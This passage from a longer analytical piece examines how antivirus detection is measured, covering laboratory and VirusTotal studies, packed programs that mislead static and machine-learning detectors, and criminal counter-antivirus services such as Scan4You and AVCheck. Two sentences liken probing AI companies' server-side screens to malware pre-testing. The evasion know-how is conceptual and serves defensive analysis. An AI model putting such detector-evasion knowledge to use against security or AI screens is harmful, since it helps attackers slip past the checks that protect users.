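Some products depend heavily on an internet connection. McAfee's scanner missed nearly 14% of the samples offline and less than 1% online, while F-Secure's results hardly changed. A scan may therefore come back clean offline when the same product would have detected malware online. AV-Comparatives adds that being online does not guarantee that the vendor's cloud service is reachable, and suggests that cloud-dependent products should warn users when they lose contact with it. A few products catch some files only in an offline scan, possibly because they apply more aggressive local rules when they cannot check the cloud's list of harmless files. Those rules can also cause more false alarms.

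The 0.21% figure for files that ran is a good measure of how many computers stayed infected, but it may slightly understate how many users were harmed. A product gets full credit for reversing the malware's changes, even if the malware was active for a while first. Restoring a computer's settings does not retrieve a password that the malware has already sent to its author.

The report does not give the number of clean files, so the false-alarm counts cannot be converted into rates. They still show that products differ in how well they distinguish malware from clean files, as well as in where they set their thresholds. If only the thresholds differed, the products with the most false alarms would have the fewest misses. But Panda had the most false alarms and the second-highest miss rate, and Kaspersky did very well on both measures.

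The test's sample selection slightly raises the miss rates, while its timing probably lowers them. AV-Comparatives starts with slightly more than 10,000 samples and removes some that every product detected, oldest first, until it reaches the target number. The laboratory stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested at the beginning of March with each product's latest updates, so vendors had about a month to add even the newest samples to their lists.

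### Following new malware day by day

Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues, in *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses* (2020), tracked how antivirus detection of new malware changed over a month. They collected malware daily between August 2017 and December 2018 from Malshare, a public repository with samples from around the world, and from a Brazilian incident response team, which gathered it from emailed abuse reports and a network of sensors. When a file was new to VirusTotal, the researchers submitted it and had the service rescan it daily for 30 days, each time with updated definitions. The study covered 28,875 samples, including malicious web pages and some Linux and Android malware, and more than a million submissions.

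Detection rates depended on the mix of samples from the start. When the researchers built sets with equal numbers from each malware family (a group of related programs) and kept only standard program files, average detection was above 98% on Windows, Linux and Android. Detection was clearly lower on the malware as originally collected. Banking malware made up 75% of the Brazilian collection and came in many file formats, including scripts, which the engines detected less often than ordinary programs. Trojans, which pose as something useful, made up 65% of the worldwide collection, and the engines were much better at detecting those. Botacin and colleagues conclude that laboratories should publish separate results for each type of malware. Those results would be more useful to a Brazilian bank customer than a more precise global average.

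On the day the researchers collected the Windows samples, fewer than half were detected by even one antivirus engine. In the worldwide collection, the share detected by at least one engine reached 55% within four days, about 65% by day 23, and 100% only on day 29.

These numbers need more caution than the paper gives them. The researchers drew the curve only for samples that some engine detected on day 30, so it had to reach 100% by then, and it leaves out samples that no engine had detected by that day. It is also strange that a third of the samples went undetected until the last week. The paper's plot of lost detections, for what appears to be the same group of samples, stays between 84% and 100% all month, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than half being detected on the first day. The study is good evidence that detection often lags, but it doesn't show that a typical vendor needs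 29 days.

A less dramatic result from the same study is easier to trust. Detection rates across all the samples, including those that no product detected, rose by up to 10% between the first day and the last.

A later University of Twente study, *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, 2024), found a rise about half that size. The researchers retrieved VirusTotal results every day for 90 days for 1,500 files that had recently been shared on MalwareBazaar, a site where the security community exchanges malware samples. On the first day of retrieval, an average of 64% of engines labelled a file malicious. The average was almost 69% after 30 days and barely changed after that. Retrieval began between four and eleven days after the files reached MalwareBazaar, so the study would have missed any rapid increase in detections in the first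 few days.

At the end of the 90 days, nearly a third of the engines' verdicts were still something other than "malicious", even though the files had been available to every vendor throughout. This suggests that slow updates were not the main problem.

### Strong engines and weak ones

The main part of the Twente study explains some of that remainder. Haq and colleagues collected more than 47 million VirusTotal verdicts on 635,478 MalwareBazaar samples submitted between September 2020 and November 2023. For about a third of the samples, some 209,000 files, no more than 60% of the engines detected malware.

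On the 20 most common malware families, nine of the 87 VirusTotal engines detected more than 95% of samples on average, while the median engine detected 72%. An average over all the engines therefore describes a product that few people would choose. The nine best engines did about as well as the online scans in the AV-Comparatives test, which caught 96.8% on average. VirusTotal's terms do not let the researchers name the engines, so we can't tell whether they come from the companies that AV-Comparatives tested.

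Some common malware was hard for most engines to detect. On average, 77% of engines detected a given sample from the Dridex family and 72% detected one from Emotet, but the figures were 51% for Qbot and 39% for Sload. Qbot and Sload were both common in the collection, with about 39,000 and 21,000 samples. Detection of Sload improved over time but stayed low, and detection of a smaller family called Valyria did not visibly improve.

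Part of the shortfall may come from how detections are counted. VirusTotal records when an engine fails, times out or does not support a file type. Haq and colleagues define a file's detection score as the proportion of its results that are "malicious", so an engine that never examined the file seems to lower the score as much as one that examined it and found nothing. That could matter for a family such as Mirai (59%), which infects routers, cameras and other Linux devices that many antivirus products were not built to protect.

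Some of the labels may also be wrong. MalwareBazaar asks its users to upload only malicious files, but Haq and colleagues acknowledge that some of the files may be benign, in which case an engine that passed them was right. They also say they don't know how representative the collection is.

Another weakness of both academic studies is that they tested engines only on malware, so they could not measure false alarms. An engine that flagged every file would have ranked first. Some of the nine best engines may have ranked highly because they are good at telling malware from clean files, and others because they flag files on weak evidence. The AV-Comparatives tests avoid this problem by also testing every product on clean files.

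### Detections that disappear

Botacin and colleagues found that antivirus products often stop detecting malware they once recognised, a problem the researchers call regression. Vendors constantly add and withdraw signatures and adjust their heuristics, and a change that catches one file can make the product miss another it used to detect.

Every engine in the study stopped detecting some files it had previously detected. More than half of the Windows samples lost a detection from at least one engine on at least one day of the month. At one point, overall detection of the worldwide samples fell by 4% from one day to the next. The losses were mostly temporary, and in more than 90% of cases at least as many engines detected the file by day 30 as had before the loss.

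"More than half" is less alarming for somebody who uses a single product, because each product could still be fairly steady. If 70 engines, roughly the number on VirusTotal, each stopped detecting just 1% of the samples at some time during the month, independently of one another, about half of the samples would lose at least one detection. Still, a clean result today doesn't prove that the same product found the file clean last week, and an administrator who rescans an archive may see warnings disappear even though the files haven't changed.

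Botacin and colleagues suggest that regression should matter more to home users, who tend to meet the same well-known malware over long periods, and that the delay before a first detection should matter more to companies. They assume these needs only as an example. Both measures would still help most buyers, but the laboratory reports described above include neither, because they record each product's performance at a single point in time.

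AV-Comparatives once checked whether vendors had begun to detect malware they had earlier missed, and reported the results in an undated note, *Vendors’ reaction to undetected malware samples*. After a September test, it sent each vendor the malicious files that its product had missed. A hundred days later, many vendors detected all of them. Six had added detection for only about 90%, which left between 0.1% and 0.8% of the whole test set undetected. A well-known vendor outside the main test series, which had received no files, had also added detection for about 90% of its misses.

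Vendors with poor scores sometimes complain that the samples they missed were harmless or too rare to matter. AV-Comparatives treats the detections vendors added later as evidence against this, which seems fair, because a vendor is unlikely to add detection for a file it believes is harmless. The exercise also shows how quickly a test set stops being a useful measure. A product that scored 100% on the September files in December might have done so simply because the laboratory had sent its vendor the files it had missed.

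### The dispute over multi-engine results

In 2012 the security company Imperva reported that antivirus products detected almost none of about 80 new malware samples when the samples first appeared. Critics objected to the small number of samples and to the use of a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. In 2015 Virus Bulletin, which tests antivirus products, replied that results from such services understate what full products can do.

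The objection about sample size is the weaker of the two. Eighty samples are too few to compare good products, but they are enough to show that detection of a particular kind of file is very poor. Even if an engine had caught five of the 80, its true detection rate on similar files would very probably be below 15%. The stronger objection is about how the files were chosen. A researcher who looks for malware that nobody has seen before will find malware that scanners miss, and the result is little guide to how well scanners detect most of the malware that reaches ordinary users.

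Virus Bulletin's objection has better support. An engine on a multi-engine service inspects a file without running it, whereas the full product may also block the web page the file came from and monitor the program as it runs. Botacin and colleagues concede that the version on VirusTotal may differ from the one on customers' machines, and they ran some of the products locally as a check. Haq and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Leka and colleagues, which found that desktop products detected malware better than the engines on VirusTotal, though it used a limited number of samples.

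The March test shows how large the effect can be when everything else stays the same. With the same products and the same samples, the miss rate fell from 3.2% for an online scan to 0.21% once the products could also react to running programs. Anyone who took the scan result for the whole product would have overstated its misses about fifteenfold. (The stronger heuristics that some vendors use on VirusTotal can push the bias the other way.)

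This defence of the full products is no reassurance to someone who relies on the scan alone. A person who uploads a file to a multi-engine service and sees no warnings has received the kind of verdict that Virus Bulletin called incomplete. So has a company that scans email attachments on a server, because the attachments won't run until an employee opens them on another machine.

### Why the measurements disagree

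Put side by side, the results look like this:

| Source and conditions | What counts as a miss | Share missed |
|---|---|---:|
| AV-Comparatives, average of 20 products | Malware runs and the product does not undo it | 0.21% |
| AV-Comparatives, same products and files | Online scan passes the file | 3.2% |
| AV-Comparatives, same products and files | Offline scan passes the file | 8.8% |
| Haq and colleagues, median engine, 20 common families | Engine does not label the file malicious | 28% |
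| Haq and colleagues, average engine, recent files after 90 days | Engine does not label the file malicious | 31% |
| Haq and colleagues, average engine, recent files on first day | Engine does not label the file malicious | 36% |

The three laboratory rows differ only in what the product was allowed to do, so the gaps between them come from the cloud connection and from watching programs run. The last two rows also follow one set of files, so the difference between them comes from the passage of time.

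The jump from 8.8% to 28% is harder to explain because nearly everything differs between the two tests. The 28% figure comes from different engines and far more of them, many of them weak. AV-Comparatives chooses its samples by consulting data on what is circulating and groups similar variants so that no one program dominates, while MalwareBazaar holds whatever its contributors upload. Some engines on VirusTotal may also lack the cloud support that made a large difference to McAfee's results. Nobody appears to have run the same recent files through both kinds of test on a large scale, which would show how much each of these differences contributes.

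The age of malware probably affects miss rates less than the academic papers imply, at least for widespread malware. The business series offers a rough check, because it includes both live web threats and a set of malware files. By the laboratory's figures, the 16 products missed an average of about 1.3% of the web threats and 1.1% of the files. The samples differ, so the comparison isn't controlled, but if the products could detect almost nothing new, they should have missed far more of the web threats. Either they recognise new attacks by their behaviour, or vendors have already found the malicious pages that a laboratory can find.

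For an accountant interpreting a clean scan of a common type of file, the most relevant figure is the online average of 3.2%, or the product's own result if it was in the test. The Twente figures are more relevant to someone using an unknown engine or a product that only scans files. If 1% of files are harmful, the chance that a file that scans clean is harmful is about 1 in 3,100 using the online average and about 1 in 355 using the Twente figure for the median engine.

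### What neither design can count

Each test design leaves out some users. The laboratory's computers have every update installed, so its results don't describe an office with old software, where attacks that failed in the test would have worked. The tests of consumer products use default settings, so a user who has switched off the cloud service or the behaviour monitor gets less protection than the results show. The multi-engine studies test only how a product inspects files, so they miss its other defences and the users it would have warned off the web page before they downloaded anything.

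A more basic problem is that both collections leave out malware that nobody has ever suspected, although every scanner misses it. A file can count as a miss only if somebody knows that it is malware. The laboratory chooses samples that it has confirmed as malicious, and MalwareBazaar's contributors upload files that they already suspect.

The Brazilian collection comes closest to an exception. The incident response team labelled those files as malicious without waiting for antivirus engines to agree, and most were new to VirusTotal when the researchers submitted them. A file could therefore enter the study even if every engine passed it. But somebody still had to report the file or a sensor had to catch it, and the researchers measured delay only for files that an engine eventually detected.

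Unidentified malware raises the true miss rate by the same formula as pre-testing, with u, the share of harmful files that nobody has identified, in place of the pre-tested share. If u is 1%, a weak engine with a measured miss rate of 28% would really miss 28.7%. A product with a measured rate of 0.21% would really miss about 1.2%, nearly six times its measured rate. The better a product does in the tests, the more its true miss rate depends on malware that the tests cannot contain.

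Researchers can put a lower limit on u by keeping files that passed and scanning them again months later. The second scan finds only malware that vendors have identified in the meantime, so it cannot find a program that someone wrote for one accountant's computer, used once and deleted.

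## Experiments with packed programs

Laboratory tests measure how often a product misses malware, but finding out which features of a file the product responded to takes a controlled experiment. A researcher scans a program known to be harmful or harmless, runs it through a packer and scans it again. Packing doesn't change what the program does, as *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) notes, so a different verdict must be due to the packing.

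### Harmless Windows files

In 2013 researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, submitted almost 8,000 Windows system files to VirusTotal, and no engine flagged any of them. The researchers then packed the files with four packers, discarded copies that no longer seemed to work, and submitted the remaining 16,663. Vigna (2017), who helped to run the study, describes it in *Unpacking Packed Malware*. Balzarotti and Vigna (2018) give the results for each packer in a conference talk, *When Malware Is Packing Heat*, and count a file as a false alarm if ten or more engines flagged it.

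| Packer | Harmless files flagged by ten or more engines |
|---|---:|
| UPX | 0% |
| BEP | 72.78% |
| NsPack | 98.72% |
| Upack | 99.88% |

Some vendors flagged certain packers on purpose, which helps explain these differences. VirusBuster, a Hungarian antivirus company, began doing so in December 2006, and Szappanos (2007), who worked there, defends the policy in *Exepacker blacklisting*. VirusBuster left UPX alone because legitimate programs commonly used it. Upack and NsPack were among the packers that anyone could download but that mostly malware used. The company blacklisted packers in this group when it judged that the benefit outweighed the false alarms.

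A blacklisted packer was the only reason for 14.2% of VirusBuster's detections among new samples. In the first quarter of 2007, blacklisting packers caught about 20,000 incoming samples, most of which would otherwise have passed, and fewer than a dozen users complained of false alarms. Complaints are a weak measure of false alarms, since a user may believe a false warning and delete the program. Szappanos concedes that the method detects the packer's code and not the malicious code, and calls it "not even a proper solution".

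Szappanos also objects to tests like the one in 2013 because anybody can produce thousands of false alarms by packing innocent files, and real users would never encounter those packed files. The objection is fair if someone quotes 99.88% as the false-alarm rate that users face. But the test still shows that the engines passed a file in one package and flagged it in another.

It is hard to say how often users meet harmless packed programs. Szappanos cites a collection of 2.9 million clean files in which fewer than 0.2% used a recognised packer. Vigna watched programs as they ran and found packing in 6% of the harmless ones and 37% of the malware. Both figures for harmless files are far below the peak of 50% that Aghakhani and colleagues found in a security vendor's files.

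In 2017, Vigna repeated the 2013 test with ten harmless files and a commercial packer. On average, 25% of 64 engines flagged each file. Some of the industry was evidently still treating packing as a sign of malware, although ten files is a very small sample and Vigna warns that engines on VirusTotal do not run in their most effective configuration.

### What a classifier learns from its training files

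At VirusBuster, people chose which packers to flag. A classifier can pick up the same habit from its training files without anyone choosing it.

Balzarotti and Vigna trained classifiers on equal numbers of harmful and harmless files. All the harmless files were unpacked, and the share of packed files among the harmful ones rose in steps from none to all. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 96.8%, which would have looked like an improvement to a developer who checked only accuracy, but the false-alarm rate on packed harmless programs rose from 7% to 52%. Packing 5% of the harmful files was enough to raise that rate to 20%, and it jumped from 36% to 52% as the packed share went from 90% to 100%.

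Aghakhani and colleagues studied the problem on a much larger scale in 2020. They began with 50,724 Windows programs in circulation in 2017: 33,681 packed and malicious, 12,647 packed and harmless, and 4,396 unpacked and harmless. To label them, they compared a security vendor's analysis of each running program with the majority verdict of seven antivirus products and, where one existed, the label in a published dataset. They discarded 4,113 files on which these sources disagreed. They then packed the collection with nine commercial or free packers and one of their own, adding 341,444 files for a total of 392,168. About 95% of the packed copies still behaved like the originals.

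The researchers asked whether an uneven spread of packers would lead a classifier to label files by their packer, and whether packing makes static classification impossible. They also asked how a carefully trained classifier performs on packers absent from its training data, and how commercial engines perform. Their main classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used 56,543 static features of each file.

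Uneven training data did mislead the classifier. When trained on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs, it had a false-alarm rate of 2.6% on new unpacked files and 23.4% on packed ones. In a more extreme test, the researchers trained it on harmless files from four packers and harmful files from the other five, then tested it with the two groups of packers swapped. Across every such division of the nine packers, accuracy never exceeded 12.57%, compared with about 50% for guessing, because the classifier was sorting the files by packer.

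Real collections are less skewed. But in the files from circulation, the researchers found 13 packers whose traces appeared only in malware, so ordinary training data probably has a milder version of the same bias.

When malicious and harmless files used the same packers, the classifier did better than the researchers had expected. Trained only on packed files, it had a false-alarm rate of 12.2% and a miss rate of 11.2%. When it was trained and tested on files from a single packer, both rates stayed below 10%. Packers evidently leave traces of the original program, though those traces may be unrelated to what the program does. The researchers' own packer encrypted the whole program, and the classifier beat guessing on those files mainly because the harmless programs in the collection happened to be larger. After the researchers removed the measurements related to size and rebalanced the others,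 accuracy fell to 50%.

*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) takes these results as evidence that classifiers can separate harmful from harmless packed files if the packers are not too novel and the training data represents them properly. The first condition is hard to meet, because malware authors often prefer custom packers and can buy packing as a service.

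### Packers missing from the training data

To test this condition, Aghakhani and colleagues left one packer at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on files from that packer. The miss rate stayed below 5% for all nine packers. The false alarm rate was between 5% and 18% for six of them, but 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three.

The next experiment produced the opposite error. The researchers trained the classifier on all nine packers and tested it on the packed files from circulation. It missed 41.84% of the malware and flagged 7.27% of the harmless programs. If 1% of files were harmful, about 1 in 220 files that passed this classifier would be harmful, compared with about 1 in 780 for the classifier trained and tested on the same packers.

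The training copies came from the same collection as the test files, so the packing was probably the main difference. But about nine in ten of the original programs were already packed before the researchers packed them, so many of the copies had two layers of packing and may not resemble anything an ordinary user would download.

When the researchers deliberately altered malware to mislead a carefully trained classifier, they defeated it almost every time.

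### Six commercial engines

In February 2019 Aghakhani and colleagues sent VirusTotal 6,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless files from each packer. They focused on six engines that, according to their makers, used machine learning on static features alone. Across the engines and packers, false-alarm rates ranged from 67% to 92% and miss rates from 9% to 34%.

Those ranges don't show how uninformative the verdicts were. The table restates the results for one commercial packer as the share of files each engine flagged.

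| Engine | Harmful files flagged | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 81.64% | 81.81% |
| 2 | 71.69% | 72.18% |
| 3 | 80.45% | 80.53% |
| 4 | 87.94% | 88.39% |
| 5 | 89.94% | 89.74% |
| 6 | 91.11% | 90.88% |

The other packers gave similar results. For every engine and packer, the two shares were within two percentage points of each other. If 1% of these files had been harmful, a clean result from engine 1 would have left the chance that a file was harmful at about 1 in 100.

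Someone who tested only malware, as the academic studies of VirusTotal did, might have thought engine 6 excellent, with a detection rate of 91%.

Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that the engines detect packing instead of maliciousness. That is broadly right, but the engines passed between a tenth and a third of the packed files, and an engine that flagged all packing would have passed none. Something else about the files must have determined which ones passed, and it had almost no connection with harm. The vendors had also had more than a year to study the originals, all of which were on VirusTotal.

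### How a false alarm becomes a training label

Researchers who need labels for thousands of files often take them from VirusTotal, for example by counting how many antivirus engines flag each file. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 harmless Windows 10 system files with a commercial packer, and more than ten engines flagged 564 of them. A researcher who treated ten detections as proof of malware would add those 564 files to the training data with the wrong label.

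A classifier trained on these labels learns that packed files are malicious. If the researcher tests it on files labelled the same way, its false alarms count as correct detections, so the score doesn't reveal the mistake. Other researchers may then use its verdicts as labels. Balzarotti and Vigna call this "dataset pollution". Nobody seems to have measured how many published datasets it affects or how badly. But Aghakhani and colleagues reviewed 30 earlier papers on static malware detection and found that ten did not mention packing and another ten covered methods that work only on unpacked programs.

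### Whether newer detectors do better

Gibert, Totosis and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection*, tested five detectors. Three convert a file into a greyscale picture, one reads the raw bytes, and one uses features that experts chose, such as the functions a program imports. The researchers disguised files with eight tools, most of them packers.

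The feature-based detector trained only on unpacked files had a miss rate and a false-alarm rate below 1% on similar files. On files from one of the encrypting packers, it flagged everything, harmful or not. On files from another tool, which disguises a file without packing it, the detector had no false alarms but missed 69% of the malware. An unfamiliar disguise can therefore raise either the false-alarm rate or the miss rate of the same detector.

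Gibert and colleagues also repeated the experiment using different packers for the harmful and harmless training files. The feature-based detector then missed more than 96% of the malware packed with tools it had learned to associate with harmless programs. The effect was weaker in some of the picture-based detectors, but all five showed it.

Training on packed files of both kinds helped, though unevenly. The feature-based detector's false-alarm rate fell from 27% to 12% for one common packer but was still 98% for the encrypting packer. The detector that reads raw bytes caught 36% of the malware packed with a third tool before this training and none afterwards.

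A large study of malware in circulation found much less cause for concern. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) found no correlation between packing and accuracy across 67,000 malware samples from 670 families and 16,611 harmless programs. Balzarotti co-wrote both this study and the one from 2020. Packing may do little harm when the training data is varied and the test files resemble it, which would be consistent with the earlier results on familiar packers.

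But two choices in that study probably made packing look like less of a problem. The researchers counted only packers and protectors that existing tools recognise, which they found in 22% of the malware, so files with custom packers went into the unpacked group. They also left out supposedly harmless programs that more than three VirusTotal engines flagged. This removed doubtful files but may also have removed the packed harmless programs that engines most often wrongly flag.

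More recent work suggests that newer kinds of model still rely on superficial features. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained two modern classifiers on six mixtures of files from the 2020 collection, each with a different share of packed harmless programs. They then approximated the classifiers with small decision trees and examined the features that mattered most in the trees. Between 85% and 90% of these features were unrelated to harmful behaviour. When every file was packed, so that packing could not distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones, the classifiers relied mainly on traces of digital certificates, which were more common in the harmless programs.

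Certificates are some evidence that a program is safe, since honest developers are more likely to sign their software. But a certificate identifies the publisher and doesn't describe what the program does. The study is limited because its main files date from 2017, it included no unpacked malware, and a simple tree may not accurately represent a complicated classifier.

Some designers now build detectors that account for packing. *ViPER* (2026) describes a model that uses an image of a file's bytes to estimate both whether the file is packed and whether it is malicious, so that it can use the first estimate to adjust the second. None of these later studies repeated the 2019 test on commercial engines, so it is still unclear how much current products have improved.

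The experiments support only the limited conclusion that some detectors learned to recognise packaging rather than harm. Such a detector may correctly flag malware, but only because of its packer. It may also pass the accountant's invoice program because the file carries a familiar certificate, whatever the program does when it runs. Its measured error rates hold only while harmful and harmless files are packaged as they were in the test. AI screens that respond to a message's wording can make the same kind of mistake.

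### Unpacking or running the file

A defender of antivirus software can reply that a scanner can recover much of what a packer hides, either by unpacking the file or by running it and observing what it does, so nobody has to judge a program by whether it is packed. Vigna argues that security teams must do this or be overwhelmed by false alarms, but Vigna co-founded the security company Lastline and may not be neutral about which products those teams need.

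The AV-Comparatives tests support the reply, since products missed far less malware once they could react to running programs. Zhong and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They tested 14 methods of sorting about 27,000 malware samples into 46 categories, before and after correcting the identification of packers and applying the right unpackers. All 14 methods improved. Average precision, the share of files placed in a category that belong there, rose by 13.6 percentage points, or by 7.4 points without one method that had failed almost completely on the packed files. Every file in this test was malware, however, so the gains don't show how much unpacking would reduce misses or false alarms.

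Unpacking also takes work. Zhong and colleagues assembled 81 unpackers, and a scanner that can't identify a file's packer may have to try several. None of the tools they tested identified the right packer for even half of the packed files. Szappanos reports that when a vendor adds support for a packer, malware authors switch to a more complicated one. A vendor can avoid writing an unpacker for each packer by running the file in an emulator, a simulated computer inside the scanner, but the program then runs at least a couple of times slower.

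Running every file in a full sandbox takes even more resources. *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Given-Wilson and colleagues, 2021) says that most detection engines lack the resources to do this, so analysts usually reserve it for studying new samples and writing signatures. *PackHero* (2025) notes that packed malware with evasive tactics often resists this kind of analysis. Dambra and colleagues found that classifiers using static features did better than those using observed behaviour, which did much worse when the record of behaviour was incomplete.

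Checking first whether a file is packed, and unpacking only those that are, takes less work, but the first check is then the weak point. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) found that three existing tools for recognising packed programs did worse on packers they had not seen before. If such a tool fails to recognise a new packer, the scanner never unpacks the file and judges it by its packing instead of its contents.

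## Criminals and states that test against antivirus before release

Malware authors can get the same antivirus products as everyone else, so they can easily test a file before releasing it. Criminals have paid for help with this testing since at least 2009, according to police and court records. The websites that sell this help, which investigators call counter-antivirus services, work much like VirusTotal.

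### Why criminals pay for private scans

A malware author could get a similar report from VirusTotal for free, but VirusTotal keeps every file, according to heise online's *Operation Endgame*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* says that legitimate scanning services also share data about uploaded files with the antivirus industry and tell their users so. An author who tests malware on such a service may therefore give antivirus vendors a copy before releasing it. Once a vendor analyses the file and adds a signature, the author's clean result is out of date.

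A private service gives the attacker the same information without sharing it with the vendors. That was the main selling point of Scan4You, for years the largest known service of this kind. AVCheck, which police closed in 2025, also let users scan files without alerting vendors (TechRadar, *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*).

People who probe a screen that runs on an AI company's own servers have to send their attempts to the company, which gives it an advantage similar to VirusTotal's. An antivirus vendor lacks this advantage when someone installs its product on a private computer and stops it from reporting back.

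### Scan4You

Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs ran Scan4You from Latvia. It opened in 2009 and closed in May 2017, after their arrest. Trend Micro, an antivirus company that helped the FBI with the case, reports in *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* that anybody could sign up. A single scan cost 15 cents, and $30 a month bought 100,000 scans. At the full allowance, each scan cost 0.03 cents, so subscribers could afford to test a file again after every change.

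Scan4You had "at least thousands of users" at its height, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. One customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from US shops, along with some 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that criminals used to infect more than 11 million computers, causing over $500 million in fraud losses. The developer connected Scan4You directly to the toolkit, so Citadel's users could test their malware without visiting the website.

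A jury convicted Bondars in May 2018 of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, conspiracy to violate the main US computer crime law, and computer intrusion. That September, the judge sentenced him to 14 years. A senior prosecutor said in the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Cyber-Criminal Residing in Latvia Convicted*, that Bondars had helped hackers "test and improve" their malware.

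In these cases, serious criminals tested their malware and later did great damage with it, but the cases don't show how much of the damage was due to the testing, because the same malware might have got through without it. At sentencing the court put the total loss at $20.5 billion, about 25 times the combined losses in the two named cases, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of testing either.

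Bondars appealed, arguing that Scan4You was a legitimate service and that its operators did not know what individual users were planning. The general argument has some force, since a law firm with a suspicious file full of client records has a good reason to want a scan that doesn't pass the file on. But the appeal court upheld the convictions, and Diaz (2020), in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, explained that the evidence about Scan4You was strong. The pair advertised on hacking forums, promoted other malware products on their site and used the service to develop their own malware. Martisevs testified that they knew they were engaged in crime, and their messages supported his testimony. The jury also weighed the charges separately, acquitting Bondars of aiding and abetting wire fraud.

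Scan4You was less private than its customers believed. It had stopped file scans from reporting back to Trend Micro, but it also let users check whether security companies had blacklisted a web address, and those checks went to Trend Micro's servers. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* explains that malware authors usually checked their addresses just before starting a campaign. The company watched these checks from 2012 and says that in many cases it blocked the new addresses before the criminals could use them. It gives no number, and it has an interest in making its work look effective. Still, the episode illustrates why criminals value secrecy in a testing service, since a vendor that can see the tests gets early warning of an attack.

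### AVCheck

On 27 May 2025, US authorities seized four internet domains and the server behind them, in coordination with the Dutch and Finnish national police. One domain belonged to AVCheck, and the others carried the names Cryptor and Crypt Guru (The Hacker News, 2025). Those others offered crypting, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* defines as using software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. A criminal could buy crypting from one service and use AVCheck to test whether it worked.

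The seizures were part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against services that malware criminals depend on. The United States, the Netherlands, France, Germany and Denmark took part, with support from Ukraine and Portugal. Undercover investigators bought services from the seized sites and concluded that the operators had designed them for crime. Investigators also allege that email addresses and other data connect the services to known ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment. Those groups had attacked victims in the United States, including the Houston area, and abroad.

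The US account rests on an affidavit, a sworn statement by investigators, which gets much less scrutiny than the evidence in a trial like Bondars's. The account also doesn't specify how many ransomware groups used the services or how often. In *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, the Netherlands Police call AVCheck one of the largest services of its kind in the world and report that suspects in Operation Endgame commonly used such services. This is better evidence that pre-testing is ordinary practice, because it concerns suspects from investigations into several malware services, not just one website's customers. However, "commonly" could mean a quarter of the suspects or nearly all of them.

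The Dutch police also set up a fake login page to warn off AVCheck's users. In January 2026 Dutch authorities arrested a 33-year-old man at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on suspicion of running the service. SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* reports that the suspect had left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure.

AVCheck advertised itself as a "scantime" checker, a term that in this trade usually means scanning a stored file rather than watching it run. A customer whose file passed would have known that it was likely to survive a scan, but not whether an antivirus product would stop it once it was running. This kind of pre-testing does most harm to people who rely on the scan alone. An attacker who installs the full products on a private computer can also test whether they stop the file when it runs.

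### How much malware attackers pre-test

Neither case shows what share of harmful files attackers have pre-tested, which a user would need to know to interpret a clean result. Scan4You's income gives only a very rough idea of how much testing was done. Trend Micro estimated that the service could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013. At its prices, that would have paid for anything from 100,000 single scans to 50 million scans on subscription. Even an exact count of scans wouldn't give the number of harmful files, since an author may scan the same file dozens of times and never release it.

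The records also cover only services that police found. A group that tests malware on its own computers needs no website and leaves no customer accounts for investigators to seize. Trend Micro thinks some counter-antivirus services began as internal tools that criminal groups later opened to paying customers. Counting the customers of known services would therefore miss some pre-testing, possibly most of it.

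Estimating a success rate is no easier, because investigators would have to follow every file that passed on Scan4You and find out how many antivirus products later caught it on victims' computers. Prosecutors had no reason to do this. They chose the customers who had done the most damage, which made sense for a trial, but those cases would make pre-testing look more effective than it usually is.

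Laboratory tests can't show how common pre-testing is, because vendors had about a month or more to add signatures for the malware files that AV-Comparatives used. A file that passed every scanner on the day of its release could easily have been in every vendor's signatures by the time of the test. Detection rates in those tests could therefore be high even if a great deal of malware was pre-tested.

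It is also unclear what happens to pre-testing when police close a service. After Scan4You shut down, Trend Micro expected its users to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major competitor still online. It saw no significant growth there and concluded that most of them had stopped using public counter-antivirus services. That may be right, but Trend Micro could see only the web address checks that reached its own servers. Users who moved to a more careful service or began testing on their own computers would have looked the same in its data as users who gave up. By 2025 there was enough demand to support AVCheck.

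More recent Dutch evidence is suggestive at best. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2026* (2026), written with the police, finds that almost every attack involves a chain of cooperating offenders and criminal services. Since attackers buy so much from specialists, more than a few probably buy antivirus tests too, but the summary of the findings does not mention such tests.

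### Flame and Stuxnet

States appear to pre-test as well, though the evidence is of a different kind and comes mainly from a vendor whose products failed to detect their malware. In 2012 Iran's computer emergency team told Mikko Hypponen, chief research officer of the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure, about malware on Iranian computers that became known as Flame. F-Secure searched its archive and found that it already had samples from 2010 and 2011. They had arrived through automated reporting, and its systems had never flagged them for a closer look.

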